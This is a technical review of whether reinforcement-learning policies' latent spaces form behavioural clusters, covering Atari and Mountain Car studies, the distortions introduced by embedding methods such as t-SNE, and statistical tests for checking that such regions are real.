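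The repairs provide no evidence for the switching claim either, because Remman and Lekkas overrode the car's actions without aiming for any particular region of latent space.

### The missing comparison with plain states

The study covered a single policy from one training run, so it cannot show whether a second run would produce similar clusters. Remman and Lekkas also did not try clustering the positions and velocities directly, which is a more serious gap.

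Because the policy network is continuous, clusters of latent points will tend to form tidy patches when plotted by position and velocity, probably even if the network's weights are random. We would therefore expect the patches in the paper's plots whether or not training had organised the latent space by behaviour.

Comparing the latent clusters with clusters of plain states would have been easy, since TRACLUS works on two-dimensional paths and has been tested on them. If the plain-state clusters matched the car's actions just as well, there would be no reason to look inside the network. A clearly better match from the same number of latent clusters would be good evidence that the latent space groups states by what the policy does in them.

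*Learning from the Test* used state trajectories to find behavioural patterns in Mountain Car, with an average of 4.2, 3.2 and 3.0 patterns at its three distance thresholds. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the count fell from 100 to 4 over the same thresholds. The Mountain Car counts come from other policies and count patterns across whole episodes that exposed a fault, so they aren't comparable with Remman and Lekkas's 42 clusters. But they were fairly stable when the threshold changed. Remman and Lekkas did not test whether their own count was stable, and their paper doesn't give the values they chose for ε or for PaCMAP's number of neighbours.

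They listed several things to improve: how they reassigned noise, how they treated randomness in policies and environments, and the simplicity of the task. In the June paper, Remman and colleagues moved to lunar lander and kept PaCMAP but not TRACLUS. They found it hard to define a mode's region, so they steered towards single latent points picked from a two-dimensional embedding.

### Encoders trained on recorded behaviour

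Other researchers have looked for behaviours by training a separate network on recordings of agents and clustering that network's internal representations. Rishav and colleagues did this for HalfCheetah, the submarine game Seaquest, and a small grid world with lava and two goals. The recordings came from partly trained agents that had reached at most a third of the best performance.

Their method has four steps:

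1. An encoder reads a sequence of up to 60 states and actions and produces a vector for each step, using only that step and earlier ones.
2. The network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 16 or 128 vectors. A decoder predicts future states from these codes, and training reduces its errors.
3. The codes become the nodes of a graph. The links are meant to be strong between codes that often follow each other and between codes that are similar.
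4. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups of strongly linked codes, and each group counts as a behaviour. The algorithm sets the number of groups from the largest gap between the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.

The formula for the links appears to contain a slip. It adds the squared distance between two codes to the strength of their link, which would favour grouping codes that are different. The software presumably favours grouping similar codes.

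The method found ten behaviours in HalfCheetah, ten in Seaquest and twelve in the grid world. Some are specific, such as crossing lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen, and preparing to jump off the hind legs. Others are vague, such as the three Seaquest clusters labelled "exploration variety" and the two grid-world clusters labelled "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration clusters to the half-trained agents, and admit that it was sometimes hard to tell what a cluster meant. They also tuned the balance between the two kinds of link to get clusters that people could interpret, so the readable labels partly reflect that tuning.

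To explain a policy's action, they trained a separate imitator on each cluster's data and found the imitator whose output was closest to the action. This connects the policy's decision to a behaviour, but only through the policy's output.

None of these steps uses a policy's activations. Suppose two lander policies choose the same action in every state, but one is a neural network and the other is a lookup table. Their recordings and clusters would be identical, even though the table has no latent space. These clusters therefore can't show how a policy's latent points are arranged.

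The same methods work on people. In *BehaviorFormer*, Schneider, Fahrner and colleagues (2026) recorded 26 people playing Minecraft and found 23 patterns of behaviour, which they sorted into seven categories, including mining, travel and farming. Their method includes training the encoder to separate its clusters, which partly explains the gaps between them. Mone and colleagues also trained their encoder for separability, by pulling together two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory and pushing different trajectories apart. This training is sensible for sorting recordings, but an ordinary policy has no such training objective, so gaps in these encoders are no reason to expect gaps in a policy.

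An encoder can also miss differences between policies. In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) mixed recordings from several policies and tried to identify which policy produced each trajectory. They scored the results from 0 (no agreement with the truth) to 1 (perfect agreement). On four simulated robots, a standard encoder followed by k-means scored at most 0.01, while one of their own methods scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Their method trains an imitator for each cluster, moves each trajectory to the imitator most likely to have produced it, and repeats. They argue that ordinary clustering of states and actions often reflects the structure of the environment or the task rather than the policy.

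Some of these scores are less impressive than others. For HalfCheetah, grouping the trajectories by total reward alone scored 0.97, so the policies were easy to tell apart. The imitator method did badly in two of the simpler tasks, scoring 0.02 and 0.12. In one of them, the policies disagreed only near the start, so a single imitator could copy them all fairly well. Hu and colleagues also prove that a set of trajectories can have several equally valid groupings. If two trajectories never show different actions in the same state, one policy could have produced both, so they don't have to be in separate groups.

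Like the HalfCheetah phases, clusters from a separate encoder could still supply labels for a test of the separation claim. The main complication is that the encoder receives many steps of history. If a lander passes through the same state while recovering from a spin and again during a normal descent, the encoder may label the two moments differently, although a feed-forward policy maps both to one latent point. An experimenter would therefore need to know how well the current state alone predicts the labels, because no feed-forward policy's latent space could separate them better.

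## Evidence from game-playing networks

The Mountain Car policy received only two numbers as input, so its latent space contained little information to organise. A network that plays a video game receives thousands of pixels and must infer from them where the balls, enemies and walls are. Researchers began mapping the latent points of such networks in 2015, nine years before Remman and colleagues stated their hypothesis.

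### What a Q-network encodes

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer while it played Space Invaders and used t-SNE to embed them in two dimensions. Frames that looked alike usually ended up close together, as did some frames that looked different but had similar expected rewards.

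The second result makes sense given what a DQN computes. For each action, it estimates a Q-value, which is the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for occasional random moves. The action head is linear, so each action still has a single convex decision region.

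The latent points of a DQN must carry more information than those of a softmax policy. Adding 5 to every score of a softmax policy changes none of its probabilities. Q-values, however, predict reward, so training will correct them if they are all 5 too high. A DQN's latent point must therefore encode how good the situation is, as well as which action is best in it.

Suppose a game has two actions, and the coordinates of each latent point are their Q-values. The points (10, 9) and (2, 1) have the same best action but lie 11.3 apart, while (10, 9) and (9, 10) have different best actions but lie only 1.4 apart. A clustering algorithm would probably group the second pair together. Such cases are likely to be common in Atari games, because one action lasts a fraction of a second and the agent can usually correct it. The Q-values within a state therefore tend to be close, while the prospects of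 different states vary a lot. As a result, regions in a DQN's latent space may reflect expected reward as much as preferred action.

### Maps of three Atari games

Tom Zahavy and colleagues developed this kind of map into a method in *Graying the black box*. They trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded 120,000 states from each game, along with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each state. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then to two with t-SNE. For each state, they also stored the Q-values, the frame, and hand-made features such as the ball's direction or the number of bricks left.

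Colouring the map by one feature at a time showed which features differed between its parts. A three-dimensional version, with arrows between consecutive states, showed how the agent moved around the map. The researchers then marked out the clusters by eye. This only partly tests the discovery claim because, although t-SNE received no labels, the researchers could see the hand-made features when they drew the borders.

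In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys them from there at little risk. In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. The ball was heading for the tunnel in one cluster, on the right of the screen in another, and bouncing back from the tunnel in the third. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open. It then passed through a single narrow place on the map to four other clusters.

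Zahavy and colleagues treat the three digging clusters together as one option, a skill with a clear start and end. These clusters are the closest these maps come to showing a region for a strategy. However, the agent stays in them partly because of the rules of the game. Destroyed bricks do not return until the next screen, so an agent that keeps the ball in play can only move from a half-dug tunnel towards a finished one. The borders between the three clusters also follow the ball rather than changes in the agent's goal.

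One of the later clusters came from a bug in the emulator, the software that runs the game, that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. These states formed their own cluster, and the network gave them high values, like the other states with a tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the dynamics of the game and not only its pixels. The high values support this interpretation, since the network had learned that a ball above the wall earns points even if the tunnel looks unfinished. The separate cluster is weaker evidence because those frames also look different from the rest.

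Seaquest is the most informative example. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air before the oxygen runs out. A player who surfaces without a diver loses a life. The map of the agent's latent points was divided mainly by whether oxygen was high or low and whether a diver was aboard. After the agent picked up a diver, its latent points moved to another part of the map, though it went on shooting as usual. When its oxygen became critically low, it rose to the surface and its latent points jumped to a refuelling cluster. Without a diver, it rose almost to the surface and kept shooting there.

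An agent with plenty of oxygen therefore behaves in much the same way with or without a diver aboard, but its latent points are in different regions in the two cases, and the region predicts what it will do when its oxygen runs low. Expected reward does not explain the division either, because having a diver did not raise the network's value estimates. But the screen shows both the oxygen level and the divers aboard, so an observer could make the same prediction without the map of the latent space. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, also suggested that the network sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy and shot at it.

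In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks left, the agent's location and the expected reward. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, and its latent points passed through the clusters in the same order. Another cluster contained states in which the agent hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. Because each behaviour happened in a different part of the maze, the map cannot show whether the network separates behaviours or just locations.

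Other regions were unrelated to behaviour. States at the end of a game, which all have a target value of zero in training, formed their own zone. States at the start formed further zones, probably because the network takes several consecutive frames as input and the software fills in the missing ones with zeros. Since these zones were also distinct on the map, a distinct region is not necessarily a behavioural mode.

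### From clusters to a transition model

Drawing borders by eye is slow, and two people may draw them differently. Baram and colleagues automated this step with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a reinforcement-learning task in terms of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The SAMDP replaces thousands of states with a few clusters, and single actions with moves from one cluster to another.

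*Graying the black box* illustrates the idea with an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and returns by an overlapping route. Clustering the agent's positions mixes the two trips, so the researchers moved the return trip to a mirror image of the maze. In a maze of width L, the position (x, y) becomes (2L − x, y) once the agent has reached the ball. If the maze is 10 squares wide, a square at x = 3 moves to 17 on the way back. With this change, the clusters matched the trips. The researchers designed the transformation by hand, but they argue that DQNs learn similar ones by themselves. The Seaquest map fits this argument, since the latent points move to a different part of the map when the agent picks up a diver, while it carries on shooting.

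For the Atari games, they described each state by three numbers: its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, all rescaled to the same variance. They grouped the states with a version of k-means that takes time into account. To place a point, it looks at the points from w steps before to w steps after, and chooses the cluster i with the smallest total:

Σ ‖xₜ₊d − μᵢ‖², summed over d from −w to w

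Here xₜ is the point at time t and μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. A point that strays towards another cluster for one step will usually stay in the same cluster as the points just before and after it.

Next, they counted the transitions between clusters, ignoring visits shorter than two steps and dropping transitions with a probability below 0.1. The window and this filtering make the model tidier than the raw activations. Because the value estimate is one of the coordinates, the clusters group states by expected reward partly by design.

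The researchers tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows with w from 1 to 7. They found smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse, so the number of clusters reflects what people can read. They ranked the models separately by transition entropy, spread within clusters, persistence, and agreement with the network's value estimates. They then compared the top model from each ranking, then the top two, and so on, until one model appeared in all four lists. The selected model was a compromise because wide windows produced longer visits but looser clusters.

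The chosen Breakout model had few transitions between clusters and recovered the agent's tunnel-digging. In an earlier version by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, the clusters varied in quality. One of the 20 Breakout clusters led mainly to a single other cluster, and its average frame clearly showed the agent digging. Two others led to several clusters and had confusing average frames. These two may combine different behaviours or cover parts of the game where the agent had no settled skill.

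### The comparison with random clusters

Baram and colleagues compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from randomly clustered states. None of the random models scored better on any of the four criteria.

Beating random clusters rules out pure chance, but it is an easy test to pass. K-means minimises the spread within clusters, and the time window favours long visits, so the method directly optimises some of what the criteria measure. Consecutive frames are also so similar that almost any orderly grouping will beat a random one. With 20 equal random clusters, the next state falls in the same cluster only 5% of the time, and the transition entropy is about 3.0, close to the maximum. If we instead cut a 1,000-step episode into 20 consecutive blocks of 50 steps, using no information about the policy, the agent stays in its block at 98% of steps and the entropy falls to about 0.10.

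As with Mountain Car, a stricter test would compare the trained network's clusters with clusters of the inputs (raw frames or hand-made features) or of an untrained network's activations.

The researchers also checked whether the small model predicts the right values. If r is the reward collected during a passage, k its length in steps, γ the discount per step and P the table of transition probabilities, the value V of each cluster should satisfy:

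V = r + γᵏPV

Solving this gives V = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r. The papers have a plus sign instead of the minus, presumably by mistake. The model's values were very similar to the DQN's estimates, which suggests that the clusters preserve the information needed to predict reward. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the value estimate was one of the three numbers used to form the clusters.

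Baram and colleagues acknowledge that their skills depend on the clustering and can reflect its artefacts. They also say the model reveals little about how the agent acts during a skill. The SAMDP therefore offers some support for separation and discovery but hardly tests preference, because it describes where the agent goes next, not which actions the agent favours on the way.

### The eject button

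*Graying the black box* also tested whether the model could help an agent hand control to a person when it is about to do badly, as an autopilot does. The researchers built the model from 100 episodes and created two transition tables, one from the best episodes and one from the worst. They then followed 60 new episodes through the clusters and stopped any episode whose transitions became more likely under the worst table than under the best.

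Suppose the agent moves from cluster A to cluster B 80% of the time in good episodes and 40% of the time in bad ones. Moving to B then doubles the odds that the episode is good. If the agent later leaves A for a cluster other than B, which happens 20% of the time in good episodes and 60% in bad ones, the odds fall to a third of their previous value. If the odds were even at the start, the two moves bring them to two to three, so the eject button stops the episode.

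Baram and colleagues compared the average score of all 60 episodes with the average of those that were allowed to finish:

| Game | All episodes | Episodes not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The agent played no better, although they describe these differences as performance gains. If one episode scores 200 and another 400, leaving out the first raises the average from 300 to 400 without changing either game. The experiment does show that movements between clusters help predict low scores in episodes not used to fit the model, at least in Breakout and Seaquest.

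The papers don't report how early the warnings came or how many episodes the button stopped. They also don't compare the button with a simpler alarm, such as stopping when the network's value estimate drops. Since the clusters contain that estimate, the simpler alarm might work just as well.

### Semantic clusters in Procgen

Baram and colleagues left open whether their approach would work for agents not trained specifically to estimate values. Zhang and colleagues studied agents trained with PPO, which learns action probabilities directly. In their conference slides, they criticize the Atari maps mainly because t-SNE produces different pictures when the number of states or the random seed changes, and because an Atari game shows the same scene over and over, so a cluster may only contain frames that look alike.

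They therefore used Procgen, a set of games that generates levels automatically. In Ninja, for example, the player jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, and the ledges are in different places in each level. If frames from different levels share a cluster, identical scenery cannot be the reason.

A module inside the agent can also replace t-SNE. The network turns each frame into a list of features. The module maps these features to a point in two dimensions, and a vector quantizer assigns the point to the nearest of eight learned codes. The final part of the policy receives both the code and the features. The module learns along with the rest of the agent, and its influence starts small so it doesn't disrupt early training.

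The resulting clusters were well separated, and the agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents. One Ninja cluster contained small jumps and another contained contact with the mushroom. The same clusters recurred in different episodes. The map also stayed stable with half as many states plotted, as expected, because a trained map is a fixed function and removing some points cannot move the others.

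The preprint *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) reports ratings by 15 people of whether the states in a cluster showed the same skill, whether the written description fitted, and whether the clusters helped them understand the agent's decisions. Mean scores ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5. People can evidently recognise the clusters, which is useful in an explanation, but the ratings cannot show that an ordinary policy contains them.

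The paper's most direct evidence about ordinary policies counts mildly against the separation claim. When Zhang and colleagues applied t-SNE to the features of a standard PPO agent, they saw no clear clusters, although a two-dimensional picture can break up or hide groups that exist in the full space. The contrast with the Atari maps is hard to interpret. The DQNs had to encode values, but they also saw the same scenery in every game, and either could have made their clusters clearer. Many PPO agents also encode some value information in the hidden layers that choose actions, because they use the same layers to estimate future reward.

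The module's clusters cannot show whether ordinary training produces an orderly latent space, because the module changes the agent. Its training can reshape the features into groups that suit the eight codes. The policy also receives the code, so it can learn to act differently for each one, and training then favours codes that are useful for choosing actions. This encourages the agent to develop something like behavioural modes. As with the pretrained encoders for pushing and navigation, the result shows only that a network can work well with an orderly latent space.

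Zhang and colleagues ran a further test with a stop-gradient, which blocks the module's training signal before it reaches the features, so the module could not reshape them. This deals with the first problem. But the two-dimensional map and the codes are still learned, so gaps on the map may not exist in the features themselves. Measuring distances between the original features would avoid this.

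The researchers also chose the number of clusters. They tried four and twelve codes as well as eight, and the agents performed no worse. Their interactive viewer showed smaller groups within the clusters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the clusters reflect meaning rather than appearance. They used varied levels and examined the pixel distances between frames, with an untrained network for comparison. The untrained network is a sensible baseline, which the Atari studies lacked, because its groups show how much order comes from appearance alone. If a trained network groups frames that differ more in their pixels, it must have learned to ignore some of those differences.

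In Ninja, touching the mushroom ends the level and brings the reward. Frames of the player touching it therefore have similar expected rewards as well as similar meanings, and either similarity could explain why the network groups them together. The cluster of small jumps is a better candidate for a behavioural mode, because a player can make small jumps far from the mushroom or close to it. If those frames stay together even when their expected rewards differ, neither appearance nor reward would easily explain the cluster.

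## Testing whether the regions are real

A region on a map of latent points may have little to do with how the policy works. The embedding method may have created it, or the clustering algorithm may have cut it out of a continuum. It may also reflect a pattern in the states that any network would pass on. Separate tests can rule out each possibility:

| Test | Measure | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
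| Original space | Share of a latent point's nearest neighbours that show the same behaviour | The embedding created the region |
| Gaps | Separation of the clusters, compared with data that have none | The region is a slice of a continuum |
| Preference | Mutual information between cluster and action | The region doesn't help predict the action |
| Controls | The same scores for plain states and untrained networks | The region comes from the situation, not from training |
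| Stability | Agreement between repeated groupings | The region depends on chance |
| New episodes | Accuracy on whole episodes kept out of the analysis | The region describes only one recording |

A region could pass all of these without causing the behaviour that goes with it, which only an intervention can test.

### How an embedding can tear a continuum

t-SNE starts by turning the distances between points into probabilities. For point i, the probability of choosing point j as a neighbour is:

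p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point has, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ to match. It then moves the points on a plane until their positions give similar probabilities. Placing two neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, but the exact distance between points that aren't neighbours has little effect on it.

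UMAP and PaCMAP also pull neighbours together and push other points apart. UMAP pulls harder than t-SNE, so its clusters are tighter, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025).

A t-SNE plot can preserve neighbourhoods almost perfectly and still show gaps that don't exist in the data. In *Mind the Gaps*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) scattered 3,000 points at random over a thin, flat square. Ignoring the thickness gives an accurate plot, but t-SNE at its default perplexity of 30 produced clusters with empty space between them. The plot still scored 0.9999 out of 1 on trustworthiness, a common measure of how well neighbourhoods are preserved. Their own measure, the Warping Index, compares the areas of triangles in the plot with their areas in the original space, and 0 means no distortion. It was 0.776 for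 the t-SNE plot and 0.001 for the accurate one.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, showed how such gaps arise. They took a finished t-SNE plot of two overlapping groups and calculated where the method would place one extra point. As they moved this point in a straight line in the original space, from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, the loss developed two minima, one in each group. Between 47% and 48% of the way across, the point's position in the plot jumped from one group to the other. A lander's latent point could likewise move smoothly from coasting to braking but appear to jump across a gap in the plot.

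When the perplexity was set too low, t-SNE also broke the data into many small false clusters in arbitrary places. Even at a perplexity of 150, it split a Swiss roll, a single rolled-up sheet, into two pieces. Mountain Car's latent points also lie on a folded sheet, so t-SNE could split them too. Liu and colleagues attribute these breaks to the whole family of methods, including UMAP and PaCMAP.

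The problem affects real data too. De Bodt and colleagues embedded measurements of 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue that had developed gradually over four months. Two methods designed for continuous data showed a continuous path, while UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. The review advises against any further computation on two-dimensional embeddings, including the clustering that the HalfCheetah phases and the automated Atari maps relied on. It describes clustering in five to ten embedded dimensions as promising but in need of more validation, so the 13-dimensional PaCMAP version of Mountain Car also lacks firm support.

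PaCMAP can also misrepresent the shape of clusters. *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model* (2025) applied it to five round clusters in four dimensions. The plot showed all five, but a model fitted to the layout was flat within each cluster instead of extending through all four dimensions. *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs* (2024) treats PaCMAP's layout after two phases as faulty and continues from there with a different method. In the June paper, Remman and colleagues cautioned that positions in a PaCMAP embedding are arbitrary and that only the relationships between points matter, but these methods can distort those relationships too.

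### What a plot loses and what it keeps

We also can't tell from a clear gap in a t-SNE plot how large the gap was in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same plot as well-separated data. If we add the same constant to every squared distance, the numerator and denominator of the formula above shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

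Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 3 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

This construction needs many dimensions because it pushes the points towards being equidistant. A 64-dimensional latent space can hold at most 65 equidistant points, so thousands of latent points can't come close to the extreme case. The theorem therefore shows that we can't generally infer the strength of separation from a plot, but a plot of a policy's latent space need not be as misleading as the extreme case.

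t-SNE could also hide rare failures. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot place a point far away from all the others, however extreme the point was in the original data. They plotted 5,050 financial transactions, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary transactions. In the same way, t-SNE could place a few unusual latent points before a crash inside an ordinary cluster.

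A flat plot of a policy's latent points unavoidably loses some information about which points are neighbours. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove that the number of dimensions needed to preserve the neighbourhoods of typical data grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A policy's latent points are not typical, since they lie on a surface with few dimensions, but for the lander that surface still has up to six continuous dimensions, which is too many for a flat plot.

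Biologists have argued over whether such plots are worth making. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) found that t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved distances no better than a method that forces the data into the shape of an elephant. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced this result but argued that distance is the wrong criterion. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, over 90% of a cell's nearest neighbours were of the same type, compared with less than 62% in the elephant plot and in two-dimensional PCA. The pattern was the same in simulated data with known types.

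The defence is convincing for data that fall into distinct types, but it doesn't cover data that form a continuum. Lause and colleagues also found that cell types were much better separated in the plots than in the original space. They suggest that noise in thousands of dimensions hides real types, but the same result would appear if the plots exaggerated the separation. Noise is a less likely explanation for a policy, whose latent points depend on only a few state variables. Both sides agree that plots distort distances, and Lause and colleagues say that any insight from a plot should be checked in the original data.

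### Checking neighbours in the original space

In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to ignore irrelevant backgrounds by making its latent states predict rewards and future latent states instead of pixels. In a UMAP plot, the latent states appeared to change with the task and not with the background. The researchers then checked this by looking at nearest neighbours in the latent space itself.

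One test used a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, with 50 episodes from each of six training runs and backgrounds drawn from 88 indoor scenes. Each frame was compared with its five nearest latent states from other episodes. With the new method, only 8.0% of these neighbours had the same background as the original frame, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3, a standard method that learns to reconstruct images. An encoder that ignored backgrounds would score about 1.1%, so the new method still kept some information about them.

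Excluding the frame's own episode was essential because the background never changed within an episode and consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the closest neighbours would otherwise have matched automatically. Freed and colleagues also divided each dimension by its spread, which cancels any rescaling of individual units. Their latent states come from a model that predicts the environment, but the method works equally well on the last hidden layer of a policy.

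For the lander, an experimenter could label each step as braking, hovering or something else, then find each step's five nearest latent points from other episodes. If 30% of all steps are braking, about 30% of a braking step's neighbours would be braking by chance. A figure of 90% would show that braking states are close together in the original latent space, but not that a gap separates them from other states.

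### Gaps and slices

A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. In the two-group example above, a is 1 and b is 3, so s is 0.67. After the shift, s drops to 0.04.

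However, a high score can occur without a gap. Points spread evenly along a line and split at the midpoint have an average score of about 0.63. The score therefore needs a baseline from data without clusters. One option is to draw random points from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the latent points, then apply the same clustering algorithm. If the real clusters are no better separated than the artificial ones, the algorithm has probably divided a continuum. A slightly better score is not enough to establish a gap, because a folded surface differs from a Gaussian even when it has no gaps.

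A policy whose latent points form a continuum may still have useful regions, just as "hot" and "cold" are useful parts of a temperature scale. But someone has to choose the borders, so it would be wrong to claim that the regions were discovered from gaps between the points.

### Mutual information and base rates

Mutual information measures how much knowing the cluster C reduces uncertainty about the action A:

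I(C; A) = Σ p(c, a) log₂ [p(c, a) / (p(c) p(a))]

The sum runs over all pairs of cluster and action, and p is the share of steps. The result is in bits and is zero if the mix of actions is the same in every cluster. It reaches its maximum, the total uncertainty about the action, if the cluster always determines the action. For continuous actions, the experimenter can first divide the thrust into a few ranges.

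Suppose the lander fires its main engine in 80% of the steps in one cluster and 78% of all steps. Knowing whether a step belongs to that cluster barely helps predict whether the engine fires. If the cluster contains a fifth of the steps, the mutual information between cluster membership and firing is 0.0004 bits, out of a possible 0.76. Now suppose the steps are split into two equal clusters, and the lander fires the engine in 98% of the steps in one and 58% in the other. The overall rate is still 78%, but the mutual information is 0.20 bits. Listing only the most common action in each cluster would miss this difference, because that action is firing the engine in both.

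Base rates distort accuracy in a similar way. A predictor that always guesses "fires" is right 78% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the predictor's accuracy on steps with the engine on and steps with it off, so the same predictor scores 50%.

Mutual information also increases with the number of clusters, just as the 42 Mountain Car clusters would have looked more consistent than the 17 anyway because there were more of them. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of clusters and score steps that were not used to form the clusters.

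### Random labels, untrained networks and plain states

Even unrelated clusters and actions show some mutual information by chance. With K clusters, M actions and N independent steps, the expected amount is roughly:

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For 10 clusters, four actions and 5,000 steps, the chance level is about 0.004 bits if every step is independent. But neighbouring steps are not independent. If the craft does the same thing for about 20 steps at a time, the recording contains closer to 250 independent observations, and the chance level rises to about 0.08 bits.

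Clusters and actions both change slowly over an episode, so shuffling the actions step by step would make the chance level look too low. A better test keeps each episode's actions in order and shifts them by a random number of steps, moving those at the end round to the beginning. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much information the two sequences share by chance. A cluster that fails this test has no demonstrated link to the action, but passing is only a minimal requirement, as beating 10,000 random groupings was for the Atari clusters.

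An untrained network is a tougher comparison. The experimenter passes the recorded states through a copy of the network with random weights, clusters the latent points, and measures the mutual information between these clusters and the trained policy's actions. A random network still maps similar states to similar points, so its clusters often predict actions fairly well. The experimenter can credit training only if the trained network's clusters predict actions better than those of several random networks.

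The third comparison, which the Mountain Car study lacked, clusters the states themselves, with height, speed and the other variables on a common scale. Ten clusters of latent points could predict the action better than ten clusters of states, because the network may have separated states that need different actions in latent space.

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for this comparison in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained simulated fruit flies without external reward, then tried to predict from the activations whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. They measured balanced accuracy and repeated the test using only the fly's movements. Some training methods made behaviour predictable, but the activations they produced did not predict turns as well as a real fly's brain activity does. Testing the activations alone would not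 have shown whether they added anything to what the fly's movements showed. These agents had recurrent networks, so their activations could carry information absent from the current observation.

The same comparisons can test strategies if labels such as "braking" replace the action. Behaviours that share an action are the most informative to compare, because the linear action head already guarantees a decision region for each action.

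### Stability

A real region should still appear after changes to the analysis that have nothing to do with the policy. The simplest change is a different random seed. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that UMAP can give different results from the same data and settings, and shows a plot of nerve-fibre data in which one class appears split in two by another. Methods for finding unreliable points in a plot can help, but they don't always locate the problem. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents one. When Liu and colleagues tried it on their torn Swiss roll, it flagged most of the points, whereas their own score picked out those at the tear.

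The next check is to repeat the clustering on different samples of episodes. Researchers can compare two groupings of the same points using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the borders move a lot from sample to sample, they depend on which episodes were recorded.

The most demanding check is to retrain the policy from new random weights. Unit 12 in one network has no relation to unit 12 in another, so the experimenter can't compare the two latent spaces directly. Instead, the experimenter can pass the same set of states through both policies, cluster each set of latent points separately, and compare the groupings. Low agreement would mean that the regions are specific to one training run. They could still be useful to an engineer who only cares about the policy in use, but they couldn't support any general statement about the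 task. The two policies may also have learned different strategies, so it makes sense to compare the groupings separately for states where both policies choose the same action.

Stability alone doesn't make a region real. If points evenly fill a long rectangle and an algorithm has to find two clusters, it will cut the rectangle across the middle nearly every time.

### Whole episodes for testing

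A cluster should also predict behaviour in episodes that the experimenter didn't use to find it. Setting aside random steps is not enough. If a random 20% of steps are for testing, 96% of those test steps (excluding the ends of episodes) have at least one immediate neighbour in the other 80%. The lander barely moves in one step, so a predictor could do well by remembering nearly identical situations.

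The experimenter therefore has to hold out whole episodes. Even these can be too similar to the rest of the data, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator will repeat an episode exactly from the same starting state, so the test episodes should begin from different states. Uncertainty estimates should also come from resampling whole episodes, because 200 episodes of 300 steps provide far fewer than 60,000 independent observations.

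### Predicting success and failure

If a policy enters certain regions before it fails, engineers should be able to predict the failure from its activations, which is the use that would matter most to them. Most recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. These models learn mainly by imitating people, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

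In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) plotted the last-layer features of one such model with t-SNE. Features from failing attempts at ten tasks gathered in one area, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one example, the features entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

They then tested several detectors on three models, training on some tasks and holding out others completely. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100. This is the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a successful one, so chance is 50. The averages were:

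| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network trained on the features | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Small feed-forward network trained on the features | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Angle to the nearest recorded features | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| K-means clusters after PCA | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |

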